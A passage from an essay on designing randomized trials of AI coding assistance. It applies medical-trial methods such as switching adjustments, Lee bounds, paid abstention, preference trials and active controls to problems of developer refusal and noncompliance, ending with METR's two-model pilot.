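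Patients assigned to nonsurgical care who switched to surgery had more pain and disability at the start than those who stayed, and more of them thought they were getting worse. Patients who avoided their assigned surgery had less pain and better physical function than those who had it.

The two ways of analyzing the trial gave very different answers. These are the results after one year, with positive numbers favoring surgery:

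| Outcome | By assignment | By treatment received |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily pain score | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Physical function score | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| Disability index | 3.2 | 15.0 |

None of the effects was statistically significant when patients were compared by the treatment they were assigned, but all were when patients were compared by the treatment they received. Weinstein and colleagues thought the comparison by assignment understated the benefit of surgery, because so many patients in both groups had ended up with the same treatment. They did not trust the comparison by treatment received either, even after adjusting for measured differences between patients. For example, those who chose surgery started out in more pain and so had more room to improve.

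The instrumental-variable ratio is too imprecise to settle the matter. *Effectiveness of intra-venous steroids for preventing surgery for lumbo-sacral radiculopathy*, a later study of the same condition, reports that after one year 41% of SPORT's surgery group had not had surgery and 43% of the other group had. The surgery rates therefore differed by only 16 points (59% against 43%). Dividing the pain effect of 2.8 by 0.16 gives 17.5, close to the as-treated figure. But the confidence interval for the 2.8 runs from −2.3 to 7.8, and dividing its ends by 0.16 gives roughly −14 to 49. Surgery could be harmful, moderately useful or very beneficial for the 16% of patients who were compliers.

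Likewise, if developers in an AI trial switched this much, using AI on 59% of the tasks where it was allowed and 43% of those where it wasn't, a small intention-to-treat effect would not be evidence that AI makes little difference.

### Switching partway through

The discussion so far has assumed that each participant either used the treatment or didn't, but many switch midway. A developer may work on a task by hand for two hours, get stuck, and turn to AI. Cancer trials have a similar problem when patients in the control group move to the new drug after their disease gets worse. The drug may then extend lives in both groups, so comparing them would understate its benefit.

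One remedy is the rank-preserving structural failure time model, which Robins and Tsiatis proposed in 1991. It estimates how long each patient would have lived without the new drug by rescaling the time they spent on it. Applied to a developer's task, the equation would be

time by hand alone = minutes worked by hand + k × minutes worked with AI

where k is the number of minutes of handwork that one minute with AI replaces. Because assignment was random, tasks in the two groups should take the same time by hand on average. Researchers therefore look for the k that makes them equal.

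Suppose AI-allowed tasks take an average of 60 minutes, all with AI, and AI-disallowed tasks take 80, with 70 by hand and 10 with AI after the developer gives in. Let k be the number of minutes of work by hand that one minute with AI replaces. If both groups of tasks require the same amount of work on average, then 60k = 70 + 10k, so k is 1.4. The tasks would have taken 84 minutes entirely by hand, so AI saves 29% of the time. The intention-to-treat comparison of 60 with 80 minutes gives a saving of only 25%.

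*Adjusting for treatment switching in the METRIC study* applies this model to a trial of the cancer drug trametinib, and the adjustment increased the drug's estimated benefit. The model assumes that the drug's effect, relative to the time spent taking it, is the same for every patient. For AI, k would have to be the same for every task and throughout each task, which is unlikely. Developers assigned to work without AI presumably use it anyway when they are stuck, and a minute of AI may help far more then.

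"Rank-preserving" refers to another strong assumption. *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials* explains that if one patient would die before another on one treatment, the same must be true if both took the alternative. Likewise, a task that takes longer than another by hand would have to take longer with AI too. Software tasks often violate this assumption. For example, writing 50 similar tests may take a day by hand and minutes with AI, while fixing a subtle bug may take an afternoon either way.

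When a trial ends before every patient has died, analysts often shorten the follow-up they count, a step called re-censoring, to avoid one bias in the adjusted survival times. *Causal inference for long-term survival in randomised trials with treatment switching* found in simulations that re-censoring usually made the treatment look better than it was, because it discards information about long-term survival. AI trials with a time limit could run into the same problem.

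A second method, inverse probability of censoring weights, does not require every participant to benefit equally. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes its use in a trial of another cancer drug, brigatinib. When a control patient switches to brigatinib, the analysts stop counting that patient from then on. They give more weight to similar control patients who have not switched, so that those patients also represent the one who did. At any given time, each remaining patient's weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability of not having switched by then.

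For example, suppose the AI-disallowed group contains ten hard tasks that take 180 minutes each by hand and ten easy ones that take 60. The true average is 120 minutes. Developers use AI on five of the hard tasks anyway. Dropping those five leaves an average of 100 minutes, which makes working by hand look faster than it is. Since half of the hard tasks remain, giving each of them a weight of 1 / 0.5, or 2, brings the average back to 120.

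This works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both switching and the outcome. If the five abandoned tasks were the hardest of the hard tasks and would have taken 300 minutes each by hand, the true average is 150 minutes, but the weighted average stays at 120. METR's developers forecast the difficulty of each task in advance, which would help, but a forecast can't account for problems the developer discovers an hour into the work. The method also needs some tasks of every kind to be finished by hand. If developers switch to AI on all ten hard tasks, the researchers have no hard-task times without AI to reweight.

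### Unfinished tasks

These corrections all need an outcome for each task, or at least for similar tasks. METR reports that one developer in its second trial completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks, so there is no completed AI-disallowed work from that developer to compare with their AI-allowed tasks.

People who are willing to work without AI can also fail to finish. In the last pilot of the skills trial, 90% of participants with AI completed both tasks within the 35-minute limit, compared with 60% of those without. If the tasks that people fail to finish without AI are the slowest ones, measuring only finished tasks makes working without AI look faster than it is.

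The economist David Lee devised a way to limit the error. Suppose developers finish 95 of 100 tasks with AI and 76 of 100 without it. If they would also finish with AI any task they would finish by hand, then, apart from chance, the 95 include 76 that they would have finished either way and 19 that they finished only because they had AI. Those 76 should be compared with the 76 finished by hand, but nobody knows which of the 95 they are.

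The 19 extra tasks are 20% of the 95 finished AI tasks. In Lee's solution, researchers remove the slowest 20% of the AI tasks and compare the rest with the by-hand tasks, then repeat the comparison with the fastest 20% removed instead. The true effect on the tasks that developers would finish with or without AI must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

To put numbers on this, suppose the by-hand tasks average 90 minutes and the finished AI tasks break down as follows:

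| Finished AI tasks | Number | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth | 19 | 20 |
| Middle three fifths | 57 | 70 |
| Slowest fifth | 19 | 160 |
| All | 95 | 78 |

Without trimming, AI appears to save 13%. Removing the slowest fifth of the AI tasks lowers their average to 57.5 minutes, a saving of 36%, while removing the fastest fifth raises it to 92.5 minutes, a slowdown of 3%. The 19 extra tasks could be anywhere in the table, because a task that people can't finish by hand can still be quick with AI. So the 36% isn't necessarily closer to the truth, even though such tasks are probably long by hand.

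Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed the method to study whether Job Corps raised wages, which are observed only for people with jobs. Ninety weeks after random assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, yet the estimated effect lay between 4.2% and 4.3%. The range was narrow because almost the same share of each group was employed. Its width depends on the difference in missing data between the groups, so a large amount missing equally from both barely widens it. In METR's first trial, developers finished about 96% of AI-allowed tasks and 94% of AI-disallowed ones, excluding those they deliberately dropped, so Lee's method would trim only two or three of the 136 finished AI-allowed tasks.

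The method depends on AI never causing a developer to abandon a task they would have finished by hand. This assumption could fail if, for example, an agent damages the code so badly that the developer gives up. The result also leaves out the 19 tasks that developers finish only with AI, which may be where AI is most valuable. The method also can't produce an estimate for METR's developer who finished nothing by hand, because the share to trim for that person alone is 100%, which leaves no tasks to compare.

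Worst-case bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, avoid any assumption about which tasks are missing. To get the best case for AI, researchers fill in the shortest plausible time for each missing task with AI and the longest for each one without. They then do the reverse to get the worst case. In the example, five times are missing with AI and 24 without. If a task can take anywhere from 5 minutes to 10 hours, AI's effect on all 100 tasks lies between a 65% saving and a 50% slowdown. If the maximum is 20 hours, the range grows to between a 79% saving and a 93% slowdown. Lee found similarly wide bounds in the Job Corps data, where the effect on wages four years after random assignment could be anything from cutting them by half to more than doubling them.

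These bounds become much tighter if researchers record how long developers worked before giving up. Suppose developers had spent two hours on each of the 24 tasks they abandoned while working by hand. The by-hand time for each task would then be at least two hours, which rules out 5 minutes, and with a 10-hour maximum the largest possible slowdown would fall from 50% to 7%. Researchers get no such minimum when a developer refuses to start a task.

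## Can payment or a choice of condition bring refusers back?

Because no statistical correction can replace the work that participants refuse to do, researchers can try to change their minds by paying them more to work without AI or by giving them some say over whether they have to. How well either approach works depends partly on why participants refuse.

### Harm or inconvenience

Patients may refuse to join a trial because they think one of the treatments would harm them. Researchers have a related ethical requirement, called equipoise, to randomize patients only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. This usually means uncertainty among experts, since a particular patient or doctor may already be convinced.

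The developers quoted by METR dislike working without AI, but they do not mention harm. One who had taken part in the first trial was "torn" about joining the second, wanting to help but enjoying AI too much to give it up. Others complained that working by hand was slow and painful.

Consent is simpler in these trials than in medicine, because a developer who works without AI loses time and comfort, which people sell to employers every day. Researchers who are sure that AI helps can therefore still fairly ask a developer to do without it for a while. The trial is also worth running when everyone agrees that AI helps, because how much it helps is still an open question.

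Researchers should probably make exceptions for some people and tasks, even though the trial then can't measure AI's effect on them. A developer with a hand injury may be unable to write code without AI, and delaying a security fix could harm the software's users.

### What would it cost?

A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give up something they already have. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for US users of AI chatbots. In March 2026, they asked each of about 1,900 people whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a single amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how valuations vary across users. Half would accept about $11, but 12% turned down even $500. The average valuation was $124.50,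 with individual valuations capped at $500.

Technical workers seem to value AI far more. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 of them, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. For someone earning $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, roughly 250 times the median in the national survey.

METR considers this weak evidence. No respondent had to give up AI or any salary. METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations rather than asking for them. The answers also varied enormously, and some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated salary. What employees would pay is also a poor measure of how much value AI adds to their work, because most of that value goes to their employers.

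If the figure is accurate, paying 50 developers who earn $10,000 a month to work without AI would cost $2,900 each, or $145,000 in total, per month. Half of all developers would want more than that and would still refuse. METR would also need a comparison group of 50 developers who were willing to accept the offer but kept AI, so it would have to approach about 200 people to find 100 willing ones. The 100 who refused would be those who value AI most, so paying the median price does not remove the bias from refusals.

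The real cost could well be higher. The salary people would give up to keep AI measures their willingness to pay, but a trial has to meet their willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the two often differ, and people typically demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it.

Employers may also need compensation. Many open-source developers could agree on their own to work without AI, but a company's staff would usually need their employer's approval. If a developer produces work worth $20,000 a month with AI and $15,000 without it, the employer loses $5,000 for each month without AI, however much the researchers pay the developer. METR suggests that future surveys ask employers how much compensation they would want.

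### Getting people to name an honest price

In an ordinary survey, people can name any price because nothing depends on it. In a negotiation, they have a reason to ask for too much. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, named after the three researchers who devised it, makes honesty the best strategy. For a month without AI, it would work like this:

1. The developer states the lowest payment they would accept.
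2. The researchers draw a price at random from a range they announced beforehand.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the developer gives up AI for the month and receives the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is lower, the developer keeps AI and receives nothing.

The stated price determines whether there is a deal, but the draw determines how much the developer gets. Suppose a developer's true price is $3,000. If they say $4,000 and the draw is $3,500, they miss a deal that would have left them $500 better off. If they say $2,000 and the draw is $2,500, they have to give up AI for $500 less than it is worth to them. Misstating the price makes no difference unless the draw falls between the stated price and the true one, so the developer can only lose by it.

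*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used the mechanism in reverse, having participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. Someone who bids $0.25 must think they have at least an even chance of success with the tool. Participants had a short tutorial first, and none reported being confused.

If METR repeated its survey, it would like to take away respondents' AI for a month with some probability. This need not be expensive. If each of 349 respondents had a 5% chance of their answer counting, about 17 would face a real offer. If METR offered each of them $2,900 to give up AI for the month and half accepted, it would pay about $25,000. All respondents would have a reason to answer honestly because any answer could count, but eight or nine people working without AI would be far too few to measure uplift.

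### People who gave up a tool for money

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated it spent more time offline, knew less about the news and were happier. Afterward, they used Facebook much less and valued it less than they had before. If AI is similar, some people who demand a high price for a month without it may be overestimating how much they would miss it.

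Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a comparable experiment with AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. After applying other criteria, such as using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, they enrolled 625 people and randomly assigned 306 to abstain for two weeks and 319 for one day.

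A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. Dropout was 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, possibly because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. A large enough payment can apparently reverse the pattern researchers usually worry about, in which people leave the group that has to give something up.

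Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely and did not significantly change how long they worked each day. The result on hours is weak evidence about uplift, because someone can work the same hours and get less done. Zhao and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a small change in hours.

The experiment shows that hundreds of people will give up AI for two weeks and that researchers can mostly enforce this. To measure uplift, researchers would also need to measure output. Even then, they would learn the effect only for people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month, which is far below the $2,900 in the example for METR's median respondent.

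### Shorter trials and higher pay

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, in the hope that more developers will comply. If the price were proportional to time, paying developers to go a week without AI would cost about $670 each, or about $33,500 for 50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people may want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. By the same reasoning, a week may cost less than a proportional share of the monthly payment.

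People will give up AI for a week for little pay partly because they can postpone tasks. A developer who agrees to work without AI from Monday to Friday can leave the most daunting task until the following Monday, after the trial has stopped measuring. Researchers could limit this by agreeing on a list of tasks with the developer before the developer knows which week will be without AI. A short trial also gives people little time to get used to working without AI again, so it may measure the disruption of losing AI more than the lasting benefit of having it.

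One problem with higher pay is that a flat amount appeals more to lower-paid developers. A payment of $2,900 is 29% of a month's salary for someone who earns $10,000 a month, but less than 12% for someone who earns $25,000. Lower-paid developers may be less experienced or live in cheaper countries, and AI may help them more or less than it helps others. Offering everyone the same percentage of their salary would reduce this bias but make the trial more expensive.

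Pay can also change how hard people work. Some may work harder because they feel well treated, so if only the developers without AI receive the extra money, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of the payment. Paying both groups the same avoids this but doubles the cost, from $145,000 to $290,000 in the earlier example. A higher hourly rate for tasks done without AI would be even worse, because it would reward developers for taking longer on those tasks, and the trial measures how long tasks take.

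People who agree for the money may still resent the condition they get. *The effect of patients’ preference on outcome*, a report on a trial of wart treatments, warns that patients who do not get the treatment they wanted may experience "resentful demoralisation" and be more likely to drop out. Developers who resent working without AI might work more slowly than they would if they had chosen to, making AI look more useful than it is. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* explains that randomization spreads people with strong preferences evenly between the groups but cannot stop those preferences from affecting results afterwards.

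### Randomizing only the people who don't mind

Some medical trials, known as patient-preference trials, give patients with a strong preference the treatment they want and randomize only the rest. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) credits Brewin and Bradley with proposing this design in 1989. It makes joining easy because nobody has to risk being assigned a treatment they strongly want to avoid.

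*Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design* (Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 such trials with almost 25,000 patients. In 26 of the trials, more than half of the patients refused randomization. The most extreme case was a study of pregnant women who had already had one caesarean. In that study, 2,323 women chose between another caesarean and a vaginal birth, and only 22 let the researchers randomize them.

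Offering a choice of condition brings in more people, but it may not increase the number who agree to be randomized. *Randomised trials comparing different healthcare settings* compares two English trials of rehabilitation for heart patients. One offered only randomization and recruited 43% of eligible patients, while the other also offered a choice and recruited 82%. Both randomized about 40% of eligible patients. The extra patients in the second trial all chose their own treatment, so comparing them has the same self-selection problem as comparing people who use AI with people who don't.

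A patient-preference trial of AI would therefore identify uplift only for developers who don't mind working without it. To get the average effect for all developers, researchers also need the effect on those who do mind. Xu, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, average the two effects, weighting each by its group's share of the participants. Suppose 30% of developers accept randomization, and AI saves them 10% of their time. If the saving for the other 70% could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, the overall saving is between 3% and 45%, assuming everyone's tasks would take equally long without AI.

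Xu and colleagues estimate a treatment's effect on people who refused randomization by comparing those with similar measured characteristics who chose different treatments. They also check how the estimate would change if an unmeasured difference had influenced those choices. Their example is a study of oral and topical ibuprofen for knee pain, in which patients with a preference could choose either.

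The method requires that, among people with any given characteristics, some choose each treatment. Developers who refuse randomization would nearly all choose AI, so hardly anyone similar to them would have chosen to work by hand. Without such people, the data contain no information about how long the refusers would take without AI.

In the 20 medical trials that Wasmann and colleagues could analyze, treatment effects in the randomized and preference groups differed by only 0.09 standard deviations on average (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.36). This similarity may not hold in trials of AI assistance. Patients who refused randomization were more likely to have tried one of the treatments before, but most developers who refuse to work without AI have used it a great deal. Their preferences are therefore probably a better guide to their own gains than the preferences of a patient choosing a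 treatment for the first time.

### Randomizing who gets a choice

A doubly randomized preference trial would measure the effect on people who prefer AI. It randomly assigns participants to work with AI, to work without it, or to choose between the two. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* shows that this design identifies the average effect for everyone, the effect on people who would choose the treatment, and the effect on people who would not.

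To see how, imagine that 80% of the people in the choice group choose AI, and that the average times per task are as follows:

| Group | Average minutes |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 |
| Free choice | 76 |
| With AI | 75 |

AI saves 25 minutes on average. The free-choice group differs from the group without AI only because the 80% who want AI have it. Their use of AI lowers the group's average time by 24 minutes, so it saves them an average of 24 / 0.8, or 30 minutes. The other 20% work by hand in the free-choice group but use AI in the AI group. Their use of AI lowers the average time by one more minute, so it saves them an average of 1 / 0.2, or 5 minutes.

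Researchers could instead ask all participants which condition they prefer and then randomize everyone. But *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* points out that people have no reason to answer truthfully if their answer doesn't affect what they get. People in the free-choice group do have a reason, because they get the condition they choose.

This design could test whether the people who want AI most also gain most from it, an assumption behind METR's lower-bound argument. But participants must still accept a one-in-three chance of working without AI, so people who refuse any such risk would stay out.

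### Randomizing before asking for consent

In 1979, the Harvard statistician Marvin Zelen proposed assigning patients to treatments before asking for their consent. One advantage, he wrote, is that patients know before consenting whether they will get the experimental treatment (quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *consent in clinical trials*, 2018).

*What is Zelen's design?* (1998) describes two versions. In the double-consent version, researchers offer all patients their assigned treatment, and anyone who declines it can have another. In the single-consent version, researchers tell only the patients assigned to the new treatment that there are two options, and give the others the usual treatment without telling them about the new one. In both versions, researchers analyze all patients, including those who declined, in the groups they were first assigned to.

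The article describes Zelen's design as probably unethical for most trials of treatments, because it randomizes people without their knowledge. It gives one exception, a trial of a breathing treatment for newborns. The researchers chose the design to avoid telling parents about a new treatment that their child might then be denied.

Developers now usually work with AI, so working without it is the experimental condition. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen group of developers money to stop using AI and let the rest work as usual. Developers would no longer have to agree to random assignment before knowing their condition, which might help with those who dislike uncertainty, but those who hate working without AI would still refuse.

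Developers who decline the offer would still be in the data. Researchers can treat refusal as noncompliance and estimate the effect on compliers, the developers who accept. If 20% accept, the estimate leaves out the other 80%, and the trial needs about 25 times as many tasks to be as precise as it would be with full compliance.

Researchers also need data on everyone's work, including people who don't know that they are in a trial. A company could use its own records, but employees may object to their employer experimenting on them. A newer design called trials within cohorts partly addresses this objection. *Challenges and Potential Solutions to Advance Global Cancer Drug Development* describes a version in which researchers follow a large group of patients, select some for an experimental treatment, and ask only those selected for additional consent.

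METR could do something similar, since it already plans to keep observing how its pool of open-source developers use AI. It could ask them once for permission both to record their work and to occasionally make them offers. Developers would then know about the experiment from the start and could turn down any offer to work without AI.

### Letting the price set the odds

In *Selective Trials*, Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg (2012) propose designs in which participants influence their own chance of treatment by showing how much they value it. The mechanism for eliciting honest prices can do this. The higher the price a developer names, the more likely they are to keep AI, but chance still decides. Among developers who name the same price, those who keep AI and those who lose it should therefore be alike on average.

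As an illustration, suppose 300 developers name one of three prices, and the researchers draw a price for each developer between $0 and $5,000, with every amount equally likely:

| Price named | Developers | Chance of losing AI | Expected number without AI | Time AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 10% |
| $3,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 25% |
| $4,500 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 40% |

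If the researchers offered everyone $2,900, only the developers in the first row would join, and the estimated saving would be 10%. With random prices, researchers can estimate the saving within each row and average the results to get 25%. Comparing everyone with AI to everyone without it would mix the effect of AI with differences between the rows, because most of the developers without AI named the lowest price.

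No developer has to work without AI for less than the price they name, so even reluctant developers have little reason to stay out of the trial. The saving from AI also rises with that price here, which is direct evidence that the people who value AI most gain most from it.

The trial is expensive, however, with an expected total of $447,500 for 130 developer-months without AI. Developers who give up AI receive the drawn price, which averages $3,000 in the first row, $4,000 in the second and $4,750 in the third. The estimate for the third row would be very imprecise because it depends on only about ten developers without AI. Drawing high prices more often would improve it, but cost more.

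Researchers can also use the random prices to check whether pay affects effort. Two developers who both name $1,000 might receive $1,500 and $4,500 for the same month without AI. If the better-paid developers work faster on average, the payment is changing the result, and researchers can estimate by how much.

Chassang and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much effort participants put into using a treatment, which researchers often can't observe. Someone who expects little from AI may barely try it, and then it will appear to do little for them. Selective trials can help separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of effort. In the table, AI might save only 10% in the first row because it suits those developers' work badly, or because they never learned to use it well. The prices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but recordings of how developers use AI might.

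The price a developer names also reflects their income and how much they dislike working by hand, so it is only a rough guide to how much time they expect AI to save. The researchers can estimate uplift only for people whose price falls within the range. Anyone who wants more than $5,000 is certain to keep AI, so the researchers never see how they work without it. This group would probably include the METR respondents who said they would give up more than a month's salary to keep AI for a month.

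## Can an older AI model replace the no-AI control?

Some developers won't work without AI for any amount a trial could pay, but many of them would probably accept a slightly worse model for a day. Researchers can therefore give the comparison group an older model instead of no AI. Medical researchers call this an active control and have long used it to test new drugs for diseases that already have an effective treatment.

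### How medicine tests a drug without a placebo group

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Trials around 1990 showed that the drug warfarin prevents about two thirds of these strokes, so researchers testing a newer drug, dabigatran, could not fairly give half the patients a placebo. The RE-LY trial instead compared two doses of dabigatran with warfarin in 18,113 patients.

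RE-LY, which compared dabigatran with warfarin, was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it aimed to show that the new treatment was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug if it is easier to take than warfarin, which requires regular blood tests. By a cautious estimate from older trials, going without warfarin raised the risk of stroke by about 92%. The researchers wanted dabigatran to keep at least half of warfarin's benefit, so they allowed its risk to be up to 46% higher than warfarin's. For the lower dose, the confidence interval ran from a 26% lower risk to an 11% higher one, well within the margin. The higher dose was more effective than warfarin, with 34% fewer strokes and related clots.

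To compare dabigatran with no treatment, researchers have to combine the new trial, which compared dabigatran with warfarin, with the older trials that compared warfarin with no treatment. If patients on warfarin have about 36% as many strokes as untreated patients, and patients on the higher dose of dabigatran have 66% as many as those on warfarin, then patients on that dose have 0.36 × 0.66, or about 24%, as many strokes as untreated patients.

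In an add-on trial, all patients keep their standard treatment and are randomly assigned to receive either the new drug or a placebo as well. Researchers usually test new epilepsy drugs this way first, because taking patients off their existing drugs could bring on seizures. In an AI version, all developers would keep their usual assistant, and a random half would also get, for example, a second agent that reviews their code. Hardly anyone would refuse, since nobody would have to give anything up. But the trial would measure only what the second agent adds, not how much the usual assistant helps.

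### Does the old treatment still work as it did?

The calculation for dabigatran assumes that warfarin was as effective in RE-LY as in the trials of 1990. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail if, for example, bacteria become resistant to an old antibiotic or patients in the new trial take their pills less reliably.

An AI model's advantage over no AI is probably much less constant than a drug's advantage over a placebo, partly because companies change models without announcing it. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about a cybersecurity study had noticed the same model refusing more requests than before, and could no longer get the earlier version. Users also learn to get more out of a model over time and may get worse at working without AI, both of which increase the model's advantage.

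If a company changes a model for everyone at once, a trial that randomizes people between two models is still a fair comparison, but it compares products that changed during the trial. The change is a bigger problem when researchers want to combine the result with an earlier trial of what they believe is the same model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. Companies would have to preserve an old model for much longer to keep it usable as a control for later studies.

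### Could the trial have found a difference?

A trial has assay sensitivity if it would detect a difference between treatments when one exists. This matters most in non-inferiority trials, which count similar results as success, because anything that hides a difference makes success more likely. In the standard example, antidepressants known to work fail to beat a placebo in roughly half of their trials, so when a trial finds a new antidepressant equal to an old one, it may be that neither had a measurable effect in that trial.

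A comparison of AI models could lack assay sensitivity if the task is so easy that both models finish it immediately, or if participants spend most of their time waiting for code to run. A poor outcome measure could also cause this problem. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model and found no significant rise in the share of their pull requests that were merged (accepted into the project) within a week. But the share was already 94.5% in the week before they switched, so even a much better model could have raised it by at most 5.5 percentage points.

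Assay sensitivity is less of a concern when researchers expect the newer model to perform better and want to measure by how much, because a clear difference between the models would show that the trial can detect one.

### The missing placebo group in HIV prevention

Trials of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, had to deal with an older treatment whose effect varied widely. A daily pill, sold as Truvada, already prevented HIV, so a placebo group would have been unethical. But the pill works only if people take it. It cut infections by 75% in an earlier trial among couples in Kenya and Uganda, but made almost no difference in FEM-PrEP, a trial of African women who mostly didn't take it. Lenacapavir could therefore beat Truvada and be either much better than no treatment or only slightly better.

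The company that makes lenacapavir, Gilead, got around this by estimating how many infections a placebo group would have had. Everyone who came forward for the trials took an HIV test. Those who already had the virus could not enrol, but their blood was still useful, because a laboratory test can distinguish infections from roughly the last six months from older ones. Suppose that screening finds 10,000 people without HIV and 120 with a recent infection. About 120 people were infected in half a year, so the rate is 120 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 2.4 infections per 100 people per year. (The real calculation also corrects for old infections that the test mistakes for recent ones.)

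In PURPOSE 1, a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, the estimated rate without prevention was 2.41 per 100 a year:

| Group | Women | Infections | Rate per 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, without prevention | – | – | 2.41 |
| Descovy, a newer daily pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| Truvada | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |
| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |

The women who got lenacapavir were in the trial for a little over 1,900 years in total. At the estimated infection rate without prevention, about 47 of them would have been infected. Few women took the pills regularly, and the infection rate on Descovy was not significantly lower than that estimated rate.

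The estimate may overstate how many participants would have been infected without the drug. People may come for screening because they suspect they have been infected, which would make the estimated rate too high. Participants also get condoms and counseling, which might have lowered their risk even without a drug. But these errors hardly matter when the drug prevents every infection. If the true rate were only half the estimate, lenacapavir would still have prevented all of the roughly 23 expected infections.

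### What would the AI counterpart be?

Gilead could estimate the rate without prevention because the people it screened were not yet using any. Most developers who volunteer for an AI trial today have used AI for months or years, so they have no recent period of work without AI to measure.

Researchers could compare developers' current work with records from before they adopted AI, but the developers' projects and skills have changed since then. A bank of tasks with recorded times from people who did them without AI may be a better comparison. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers want shared libraries of standard tasks, mainly because good tasks are expensive to design and organizations could split the cost. If such a library also stored times without AI, later trials could use those times instead of recruiting new people to work without it. It would make sense to collect these times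 soon, while some skilled people still agree to work without AI.

The people who supplied the stored times might be faster or slower than the later participants, because people would not have been randomly assigned to the two groups. This matters less when the effect is large, as it was with lenacapavir. If the stored times could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a measured speedup of 10x would mean a true speedup of between 6.7x and 15x, which is still informative, but a measured speedup of 1.3x could mean anything from a slowdown to a speedup of nearly 2x.

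### METR's comparison of two models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, published by METR on November 30, 2026, reports a pilot of a trial with an active control. Participants were randomly assigned to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data, and speeding it up is a realistic AI research task.

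Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8x speedup (8 / 4.4), which means 45% less time. METR published the result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

The design avoids several problems that spoiled METR's trial of late 2025. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a task. The task has no fixed end, because a script can always be made faster, so nobody can fail to finish it, and everyone's script has a running time when the eight hours are up. A computer can measure that time, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Counting active human time should also avoid the earlier trial's problems timing work done by agents.

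An older model also lets researchers hide which treatment a participant is getting. Paskov and colleagues explain that this is often infeasible in AI trials because people can tell whether they are using AI, and their expectations may then affect how they work. If the two models have the same interface, researchers can hide their names, though experienced users might still recognize a model by how it writes or how well it codes.

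However, this design allows a new kind of noncompliance. A participant assigned to Opus 4.6 could use Fable 5 through a personal account, and to catch this in a screen recording, a reviewer would have to notice which assistant the participant was using. Like covert AI use in a no-AI group, switching models would shrink the measured speedup.

### How to read the 1.8x

The speedup depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the groups. In this made-up example, participants try to cut the running time of a script:

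| Running time reached | Hours with older model | Hours with newer model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25x |
| 33 minutes | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5x |
| 30 minutes | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.8x |

Improvements get harder to find as the work goes on, so the older model's users need 3.5 hours to cut the last three minutes from the script's runtime. A small advantage at that stage therefore saves a lot of time. If the newer model's users get the script down to 28 minutes by the end of the eight hours, their script is only 7% faster than the other group's, although the speedup is 1.8x. The 7% matters more to someone who wants the best possible script by tonight, and the 1.8x to someone who wants a certain improvement as soon as possible.

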